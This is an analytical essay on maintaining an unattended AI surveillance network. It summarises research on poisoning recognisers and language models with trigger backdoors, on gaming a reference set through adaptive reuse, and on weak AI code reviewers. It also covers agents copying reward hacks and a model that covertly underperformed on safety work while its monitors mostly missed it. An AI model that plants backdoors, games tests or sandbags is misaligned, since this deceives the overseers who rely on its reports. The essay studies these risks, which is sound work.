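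Systems that gave more weight to recent pictures were easier to poison. For one recogniser, the extra weight raised the attack's success rate after three poisoned pictures from 9% to 55%.

Software can detect the attack because the poisoned pictures all push the template in the same direction. The researchers' detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second picture. But it also rejected about 7% of genuine updates for most kinds of change, such as ageing or facial hair, and about 14% when people put on glasses.

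In the checkpoint network, the attack would be most useful against templates of officials whom the gates let through. Keeping only the original photographs would protect the watch list from it, but these would match wanted people less well as those people aged.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

The AI that maintains the network's code is probably built on a language model trained on enormous amounts of public text. An attacker could plant a backdoor through that text, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

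In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, in a project involving the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

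The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, a process closer to the checkpoint network's monthly retraining. Mixing in more clean data is therefore a weak defence. However, further training on only clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

Two follow-ups from 2026 disagree about how well poison survives later training in larger models:

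- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. Given 32 attempts at each request containing an ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, and the smallest for 13.1%. A rarer trigger worked far less often.
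- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a competitor. After clean training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%.

One team planted a triggered action and the other a general preference, so both results could be right. The largest models tested had only 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so neither result establishes what happens in today's leading models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. At the largest size, poisoned models averaged 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%.

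Getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data would take far more than 250 attempts. Graf and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of web pages have comment sections, that 71.9% of planted comments would survive conversion to plain text, and that 5.5% of those would survive the developers' filters. At those rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try to comment on roughly 190,000 pages.

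A network that retrains only on data from its gates doesn't learn from web comments. But the ruler may start with a general model that somebody else has already poisoned, and may have no engineer left to investigate when the trigger appears.

### How many people it takes to steer a model

Ordinary people could also change a model by coordinating what they do. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups whose members all add the same signal to their data, so that the model learns to associate it with an outcome they want. If the model fits its data as well as possible, the group's success rate is at least:

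1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- Δ measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal point to a different outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (with certainty).

The formula depends on how rare the signal is, because the group competes only with other people's data that contain that signal. The table shows the group size that guarantees 90% success in the hardest case, where Δ is 1. Smaller groups might also succeed.

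| Ordinary records that contain the signal | Group's share of the data | People among 100,000 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 990 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 9,100 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 50,000 |

These figures assume that members control both their data and the labels attached to them. Hardt and colleagues tested how much control over labels matters, using nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés that a language model sorted by skill. When the group could change both text and labels, it succeeded with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category. Even then, it could get the target skill onto the model's list of predictions but not reliably to the top.

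Travellers are closer to the second position, because they can change what the cameras record but the network assigns the labels. Their signal would also have to be one the risk model uses, and the recogniser could still match their faces to the watch list.

Several groups acting at once can interfere with one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's effectiveness sometimes fell from almost 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) that real movements are usually split into several groups. Their method lets each group estimate its influence with only partial knowledge of the others.

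### Obstacles under surveillance

A group at the checkpoints would struggle to tell whether its plan was working. Unlike freelancers, who can see which jobs a platform offers them, travellers never see their risk scores. The old recogniser flags 135 innocent people a day out of about 100,000, so a group of 100 ordinary travellers would expect about one flag a week. Even if their signal halved that rate, they would need months to notice.

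Coordination is also dangerous. If each member has a 1% chance of informing the authorities, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of keeping its secret, and a group of 990 has less than one chance in 10,000. A ruler who knew the signal could identify everyone who used it. Hardt and colleagues add that people can often benefit from a group's success without joining, which makes recruitment harder even where it is safe.

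Attacks outside the laboratory have often been evasion. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that in most known attacks, spammers disguised their messages instead of corrupting the filter's training. The resistance to state surveillance described earlier, including masks, changed routes and coded language, is also evasion.

Hardt and colleagues cite people who have tried to steer platforms. Some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts so that the platform doesn't promote the originals, and other people have created bots to influence navigation apps. These people can see some of the results and risk little by trying. A foreign intelligence service would be better able than local dissidents to poison a police system, since it could coordinate in secret and test its methods on similar software.

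### What the defences cost

An operator has several ways to make poisoning harder, and most of them also slow the system's response to real change.

| Defence | Effect on poisoning | Cost to the checkpoint network |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain less often | Gives attackers fewer updates to influence | Adapts later to new cameras and travel habits |
| Screen each new example | Removes data that make the model worse on cases with known answers | Needs ground truth, and may reject unfamiliar but genuine cases |
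| Reduce the influence of extreme values | Limits what a small amount of unusual data can do | May learn rare new patterns more slowly |
| Accept data only from trusted sources | Excludes most attackers | Loses most of its new examples and depends on whoever supplies the rest |
| Stop learning from the public | Closes this route completely | Falls behind as the population changes |

Some of these drawbacks can be small. In Huang and colleagues' spam experiment, screening rejected every message stuffed with ordinary words. With screening, the filter correctly classified 95% of legitimate mail, down from 98%, and detected 87% of spam, up from 80%. Rubinstein and colleagues built a detector that relies on medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. It resisted poisoning much better than the original and performed almost as well on clean data.

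However, the spam filter had a set of messages that people had labelled correctly. The checkpoint network could use its original human-labelled pictures in the same way, but as these went out of date, the screening might reject examples the recogniser needed.

A ruler who feared poisoning could freeze the models, but that would make evasion easier, because a disguise that worked once would keep working until someone updated the recogniser.

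## Fixed reference tests, automatic rollback and AI reviewers

A ruler who doesn't want to freeze the network can let it keep updating and have software test every new version. This is called a release gate. For the checkpoint network's monthly retraining, it could work as follows:

1. The new recogniser matches faces in a reference set, a fixed collection of pictures whose correct answers people have verified. The software rejects any version that scores below a threshold.
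2. A version that passes handles a random 5% of travellers, while the old version handles the rest.
3. Software compares the two groups' figures, such as flags, crashes and patrols that fail to arrive.
4. If a figure crosses its limit, a rollback returns all travellers to the old version. Otherwise the new version's share rises in stages to 100%.

The trial on live traffic catches frequent, visible problems. For example, the retrained recogniser that doubled the number of flags would produce about 42 in a three-day trial, compared with 21 from the old one. But only ten wanted people pass the gates each day, so the trial would include one or two of them, far too few to show whether the new version misses more wanted people. The reference set can show this because its builders can include every picture they have of wanted people.

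### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

As with gradual poisoning, a gate that compared each version only with the previous one would let a slow decline through. If each release may lose up to half a point of accuracy, the recogniser can fall from 95% to 85% over 20 monthly releases without failing a check. If the gate instead compares every version with the last one that engineers approved, it rejects anything below 94.5% and catches the same decline in the second month.

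The reference set also has to be large enough to tell a real decline from chance. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 3,900 verified cases:

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.94 × 0.06))² / 0.01² ≈ 3,900

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.01 is the size of the fall. The formula is for a two-sided test, which also detects improvements. A test that detects only declines needs about 3,100 cases, the number used in the earlier estimate of three years of audits. Detecting a fall of half a percentage point with the two-sided test takes about 15,000 cases.

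Testing both versions on the same pictures reduces the number of pictures needed, because the cases on which they agree cancel out. If the new version gets wrong 1.5% of the pictures that the old version got right, and gets right 0.5% that the old version got wrong, about 1,600 pictures are enough to detect the one-point fall in accuracy.

However, each group of travellers needs its own test cases. A random sample of 3,900 would include only about 39 members of an ethnic group that makes up 1% of the population, and probably nobody affected by an evacuation.

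### When the city no longer resembles the reference set

Stored photographs do not change, and a label recording that two of them show the same man will be as correct in 2036 as it was in 2026. But the collection gradually becomes less representative of the people and cameras at the gates.

Suppose the recogniser is right on 95% of cases like those in the reference set and 80% of other cases. If half the traffic is unlike the reference set after ten years, the true accuracy is 87.5%, but the gate still measures 95%. The gate might also reject an improvement, as the table shows.

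| | Cases like the reference set | Other cases | True accuracy | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current recogniser | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | Passes |
| Recogniser retrained on recent pictures | 94% | 90% | 92% | Fails, because 94% is below 94.5% |

A human reviewer would probably accept the retrained version and add recent pictures to the reference set. The network could add pictures too, but it has no verified labels for them. If it used its own labels, it would be testing each recogniser against the mistakes of earlier ones. Travel times and patrol arrivals don't have this problem because new ground truth keeps coming in.

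### Overfitting to the reference set

A reference set also becomes less reliable with use, even if the city never changes. Each score gives the AI a little information about the cases in the set, so it can end up tuning new versions to those particular cases without seeing the answers.

As an extreme example, suppose the reference set contains 1,000 pairs of photographs so blurred that any recogniser can only guess whether they show the same person. The AI submits a list of random guesses and sees the score. If the score is below half, it reverses every guess on the list. After repeating this many times, it takes the majority answer across the lists for each pair.

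| Lists scored | Accuracy of the vote on the reference pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because what the AI tries next depends on earlier scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that a set of *n* cases with exact scores supports only about *n* adaptive tests. Adding random noise to each score raises this to roughly *n*², which is about the limit for any computationally efficient method. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) describes the same result in terms of the data needed. To run 100 times as many tests, an operator needs 100 times as many cases if the scores are exact, but only about ten times as many if noise is added.

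If the checkpoint network compared 100 candidate models a month, it would reach 3,900 tests in a little over three years. With noisy scores, the corresponding number of tests is about 15 million. But these figures are based on growth rates that don't account for how precise the scores must be. In the theorem for noisy scores, requiring answers within one percentage point multiplies the number of cases needed by 100,000, so a set of 3,900 cases has no proven protection at that precision.

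Ordinary model development exploits a test set less thoroughly than the guessing scheme does, but it still leads to overfitting. Dwork and colleagues give the example of competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one test set and are then ranked on another that nobody has used. Comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting.

In a later paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the same researchers introduced Thresholdout, which limits what each test reveals. It compares a model's score on its training data with its score on the reference set. If the two are close, the AI learns only that they are; otherwise it receives a noisy score. This allows the number of tests to grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the models overfit no more than about *n*² times.

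Thresholdout assumes that the training data and the reference set come from the same population, so it does not help when the city changes. It would also work poorly if the recogniser labelled its own training data, because the training scores would be misleadingly high and would often differ from the reference scores, which would use up the allowance.

A simpler precaution is to report only whether a version passed, and to keep some tests sealed. If engineers left ten sealed sets of 3,900 cases and the network opened one each year, it would have an unused test every year for a decade. This would take 39,000 verified cases, and the last set would be ten years out of date when the network opened it.

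### What rollback cannot restore

A rollback restores the earlier program or model but doesn't undo what the failed version did while it was running. Over two days, a faulty version could send 300 patrols, delete old pictures and add thousands of wrong labels to the data for the next retraining. After the rollback, the pictures would still be missing, the labels would still be wrong, and anyone shot by an armed patrol would still be injured or dead.

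Before leaving, engineers could protect the data by putting it in append-only storage, which lets programs add records but not change or delete them. If each record also included the version number of the model that produced it, the system could exclude a failed version's labels from future training after a rollback.

Harm to people can only be limited in advance. In the 5% trial, a version with the usual flag rate would send about seven patrols a day instead of 142. A longer trial at a low share gives the software more time to detect a fault but also delays every useful update.

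Rollback also requires an earlier version that still works. If the city has since replaced its cameras, the old recogniser may do worse than the faulty new one.

### Machine-checked proof

Reference tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If a version makes no serious mistakes in 3,900 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 1 in 1,300 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

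A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The specification states precisely what the program must do. A programmer or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. The computer applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so the check doesn't depend on the AI's honesty or judgment.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026. The proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 agents then reproduced it in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing the work.

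People still decided what the agents had to prove. In the second project, they supplied 60 statements, the definitions those statements used and 47 results from the earlier proof. In the first, a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's main community library. This check is essential because Lean accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The midnight patch shows what a specification can do for ordinary code. The function should return the right duration for any trip shorter than a day:

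```text
For every start time a and duration d from 0 to 1,439 minutes:
minutes_between(a, (a + d) % 1440) = d
```

This one statement covers more than two million combinations. The correct patch meets it, but the overfitting patch fails on the 40-minute trip that starts at 23:40.

But the specification assumes that clocks never change. On the autumn night when they go back from 02:00 to 01:00, a 20-minute trip that starts at 01:50 ends at 01:10. The proved function follows the specification and returns 1,400 minutes.

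Much of what the network does has no usable specification, because nobody can write a formula for when two photographs show the same person or when a traveller is dangerous. Proof is better suited to the code around the models, where engineers could specify that no program may install a version that failed its tests, that nothing may delete the reference set, and that no patrol may stop a government car without a second match. If the checker rejected any patch that lacked a proof, and no patch could alter the checker, those rules would hold through thousands of later changes.

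### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulators already allow some updates without reviewing each one. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI submits a plan with three parts. Each part has an equivalent in the checkpoint network.

| Part of the plan | Equivalent in the checkpoint network |
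|---|---|
| The planned changes | Monthly retraining on pictures from the same cameras |
| How the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them | The reference set, the thresholds and the 5% trial |
| An assessment of their impact | The expected effect on false matches and missed suspects |

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. A ruler could use a similar arrangement by having engineers write the plan before they left.

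Unplanned changes would be difficult, such as replacing a discontinued camera model. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA's guidance also covers which changes still require a new submission. A manufacturer can submit those changes to the regulator. The unattended network would have to refuse the change or approve its own exception.

### Why AI reviewers miss the same faults

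AI reviewers could assess changes that fall outside a plan, and the network could use several of them. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If *p* is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of faults. The second reviewer then catches 45% of the faults that the first one missed, compared with 90% if their misses were uncorrelated.

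Engineers faced this problem long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested the idea with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching a missile interceptor. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases.

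Individually, the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Around half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

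*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. In 429 cases, at least two of the 48 accepted programs failed on the same case, compared with 115 expected. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake, which appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools.

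Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, which the other two programs in a group can easily outvote. Voting did much less to prevent failures from shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times.

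*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

Using different developers may not help much with the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

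*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

By this measure, ten weaker judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. Adding diverse judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors with a small set of trusted examples, so the network would again depend on verified answers.

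*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a partial check for shared errors, in which pairs of models judge claims that cannot both be true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check would reveal contradictions, but not a mistake that both models make consistently.

### How many bad patches AI reviewers catch

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers, each at low, medium and high effort, on 90 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Stricter tests and a check of every label classed 55 of the patches as wrong. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches, compared with 67% at low effort. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct patches.

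Some of the patches counted as wrong may have been adequate, because for 32 of the 55, the bug report might not require what the stricter test checks.

The best reviewer would let through about 18 of the roughly 40 undetected faults a year estimated earlier for the checkpoint network. If its false alarm rate were average, it would also block almost 90 good patches. An Opus review costs about nine cents, so the filter is clearly worthwhile, but it would still leave more faults than the ten a year assumed at the start.

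*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a known defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers and not decide alone what to merge. But the projects had already merged all of these changes, so the AI was finding defects that people had let through. The models were also older than those in the Claude study.

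Self-review is particularly unpredictable. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old Python code and then checked whether its behavior had changed. They caught about 68% of unintended changes, but one model approved all of its own errors and another, which made the most errors, caught all of its own. In some reviews, the model correctly explained that division works differently in the new version of Python but still concluded that the result would be unchanged.

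Repeating a review with the same model can help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured an overlap of only 52.2% between the findings of reviews by the same model. Letting reviewers edit code is riskier, since they can introduce new faults. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore counts the regressions a reviewer causes as well as the errors it fixes.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view to Pereira and colleagues, arguing that AI agents can replace human inspection. It accepts that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up. The paper proposes requiring several different agents to agree and training them to answer "I don't know". The evidence on correlated errors suggests agreement will add less protection than it appears to. The checkpoint network has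 no person to take over uncertain cases, so an "I don't know" would help only if the network treated it as a rejection.

### When agents copy a cheat

If a release gate accepts a bad patch, later agents may imitate it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that simply returns the answer the test expects. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. After seeing in a shared record that a teammate had cheated successfully, 94% did.

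The overfitting midnight patch is this kind of cheat because it returns 20 minutes for the one trip in the test. In the checkpoint network, the code and its history would be the shared record.

Catching cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record (34%) still cheated. This suggests that a system should hide rejected patches from other agents as well as block their deployment.

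Cheating also carried over to new tasks. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat started another problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The checkpoint network could therefore prevent much of the carry-over by starting a new agent for each patch. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one test with a single cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

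Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating would start or spread in routine maintenance. The results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

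An agent that honestly reports a test as faulty may still be wrong. If AI can remove tests it considers faulty, it could weaken the release gate by mistake, but if no test can be removed, one that really is faulty will block correct patches for as long as the network runs.

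## Knowledge that leaves with human engineers

When engineers leave, they take with them much of what they know about the code and its tests. An engineer who helped build the checkpoint network, for example, might remember why someone wrote the test that now looks faulty.

Some of this knowledge is lost only because nobody wrote it down. If no document records that the city has enough patrols for 150 dispatches a day, an engineer could add that on their last afternoon. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who study weapons technology, defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone cannot pass it on. For example, an engineer might look at a morning's alarms and suspect a failing cable without being able to list the signs. A ruler can pay for better manuals before the staff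 leave, but manuals will not teach anyone this skill.

### What programmers know about a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that code and manuals are secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it was written that way. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

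One of Naur's two cases is about a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for a programming language, and group B wanted to adapt it to an extended version of that language. Group B had the full code, the documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. The documentation discussed the features of the existing design at length, but in several major instances group B proposed patches that ignored them. Group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

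The other case is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. Programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly got stuck on problems the first group could easily solve.

Naur calls a program dead once the team that understands it has broken up. It can keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when it needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. Unless AI can take over the engineers' understanding, the checkpoint network would be dead in this sense from the day they left, even if every gate worked perfectly.

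Naur also claims that nobody can recover a program's theory from documentation alone, and advises a new team to discard the code and start afresh. Two cases without measurements cannot support a claim that strong. Part of his argument is also dated. He holds that programmers recognise similarities that nobody can express as rules, just as people recognise faces. The checkpoint network's recogniser identifies faces every day, although nobody wrote rules for it. Even if engineers cannot state what they know, AI may still be able to learn it.

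### Engineers kept only for emergencies

A ruler could keep a few engineers on call instead of a full team. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such people may perform badly when they are needed. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, where designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to a human operator, including unusual failures, which take more skill to handle than routine operation. But an operator who only watches a machine gets no practice, so physical skills deteriorate and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall.

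Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called to an emergency has to act without that preparation. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides it until it is beyond control. The checkpoint network would hide faults in the same way if it kept resetting its threshold to hold the number of flags steady.

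If the network has one failure a year that software cannot fix, and three engineers take turns on call, each would handle a real failure once every three years on average. Bainbridge suggests letting operators take control briefly each shift or practise on a simulator, but notes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The engineers could write a few of the 20 weekly patches themselves. This would keep them in practice, but the ruler would still depend on people who might refuse.

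The network's later on-call engineers would have a harder time than the first ones, who built it, because they would only have watched it run. Bainbridge mentions a similar concern about the automated plants of the early 1980s, which relied on skills their operators had gained by running plants manually and that later operators could not have.

Recent studies of people who work with AI suggest the same thing. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. After the introduction, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

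In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored lower on a test of what they had learned. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect, but the experiment covers a single short task and measures learning, not the loss of existing skills.

### Lost knowledge in nuclear weapons programmes

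Nuclear weapon design is a well-studied case of technical knowledge that governments badly wanted to keep. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that it depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the ability could be partly lost if designers stopped practising and trained no successors.

According to a summary in The Independent, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

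That history shows that published physics was not enough, but not how much of the difficulty came from missing tacit skill and how much from the volume of work. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country needs, including money, computing power and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Several countries have built nuclear weapons since, so a lack of experienced designers delays a programme without necessarily stopping it.

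The United States lost some of its knowledge of how to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its nuclear warheads. When the government needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, it had few records of the original process, and most of the people who had made the material had left. Restarting production delayed the refurbishment and raised its cost.

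Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product had faults. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed and that modern purification removed. The original workers had not known this either, so neither better manuals nor interviews would have revealed it. The old process had worked partly by accident, and only experiments could show why. An unattended system could contain many such accidents. For example, a recogniser might work well at one gate only because of a lamp that the city plans to replace.

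### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. Amazon reviewed the outages at a weekly operations meeting on 10 March.

A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The note listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" among the causes. The Financial Times, which obtained the documents, saw two versions of one document and reported that someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. It also reported that junior and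 mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes much of this. The table compares its statement with the press reports.

| Question | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon's public reply |
|---|---|---|
| How far was AI involved? | AI-assisted changes contributed to a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
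| What went wrong in the AI-related case? | Amazon's coding assistant, Q, contributed to an outage on 2 March | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki |
| Must senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, for junior and mid-level staff | No |

Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than they should have, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports the company's denial of the sign-off rule. Hale's article on the review bottleneck presents the rule as fact, so it is weaker evidence of a return to human review than it first appears.

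The evidence is better for a broader, temporary restriction. Citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems had to use a documentation and approval tool and get two people to review their work. Both accounts could be true, because these rules applied to every change to the systems, whether or not AI was involved.

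According to the same documents, an outage on 2 March, in which Q played a part, lost about 120,000 orders. Another on 5 March lost 6.3 million, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. The larger outage is therefore evidence for keeping a release procedure, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

An earlier dispute followed a similar course. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one cloud service in December 2025 but blamed a user who had misconfigured access controls, not the AI tool. When people and AI work on the same change, a company has some choice in which to name as the cause.

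The outdated wiki is the detail most relevant to tacit knowledge, because someone who had worked on the system for years might have known the page was out of date even though it wasn't marked as such. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in October and January, but its statement does not mention departures, and there is no sign that anyone with this knowledge had recently left.

A 90-day reset that began in mid-March would have ended in June, and it is unclear whether any of the extra review continued. By autumn, Amazon was encouraging more automation. In a memo titled *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told Amazon's engineers that AI would be at the centre of future practice and that long-term outcomes were the best measure of their work.

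In November, Amazon's coding tool Kiro gained an option that lets a language model approve an agent's routine actions. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that the command-line version requested permission for 15.8% of actions in one week, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. Users therefore refused about 1 in 220 of all actions. The approvals cover single steps such as running a test, not deployment, and the model still refers uncertain cases to a person.

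### Whether AI could hold the knowledge instead

The main objection is that the AI doing the maintenance might acquire the working knowledge itself. It would not retire, and making 1,040 changes a year would keep it in practice. It could record its reason for every change and reread the whole history before making the next one, which no human team has time to do.

In the SWE-Maintain experiment, agents did better on code by human developers they could not consult than on code they had written themselves. This is some evidence against the view that understanding of a program is lost when its developers leave, since in that case the agents should have done worse on the human code. But each episode had only three tasks, and tests decided whether a change succeeded. Group B's patches to the compiler might have passed tests too, and the damage to its design became clear only over years. Agents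 in longer experiments similarly kept adding rules to functions that were already too large.

AI also makes Naur's advice to start afresh more practical. Agents needed little more than a day to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so rewriting the network's code might take days. But those agents had an exact statement of what to prove. The network's closest equivalent is its old code, in which a deliberate exception for government cars can look just like a mistake.

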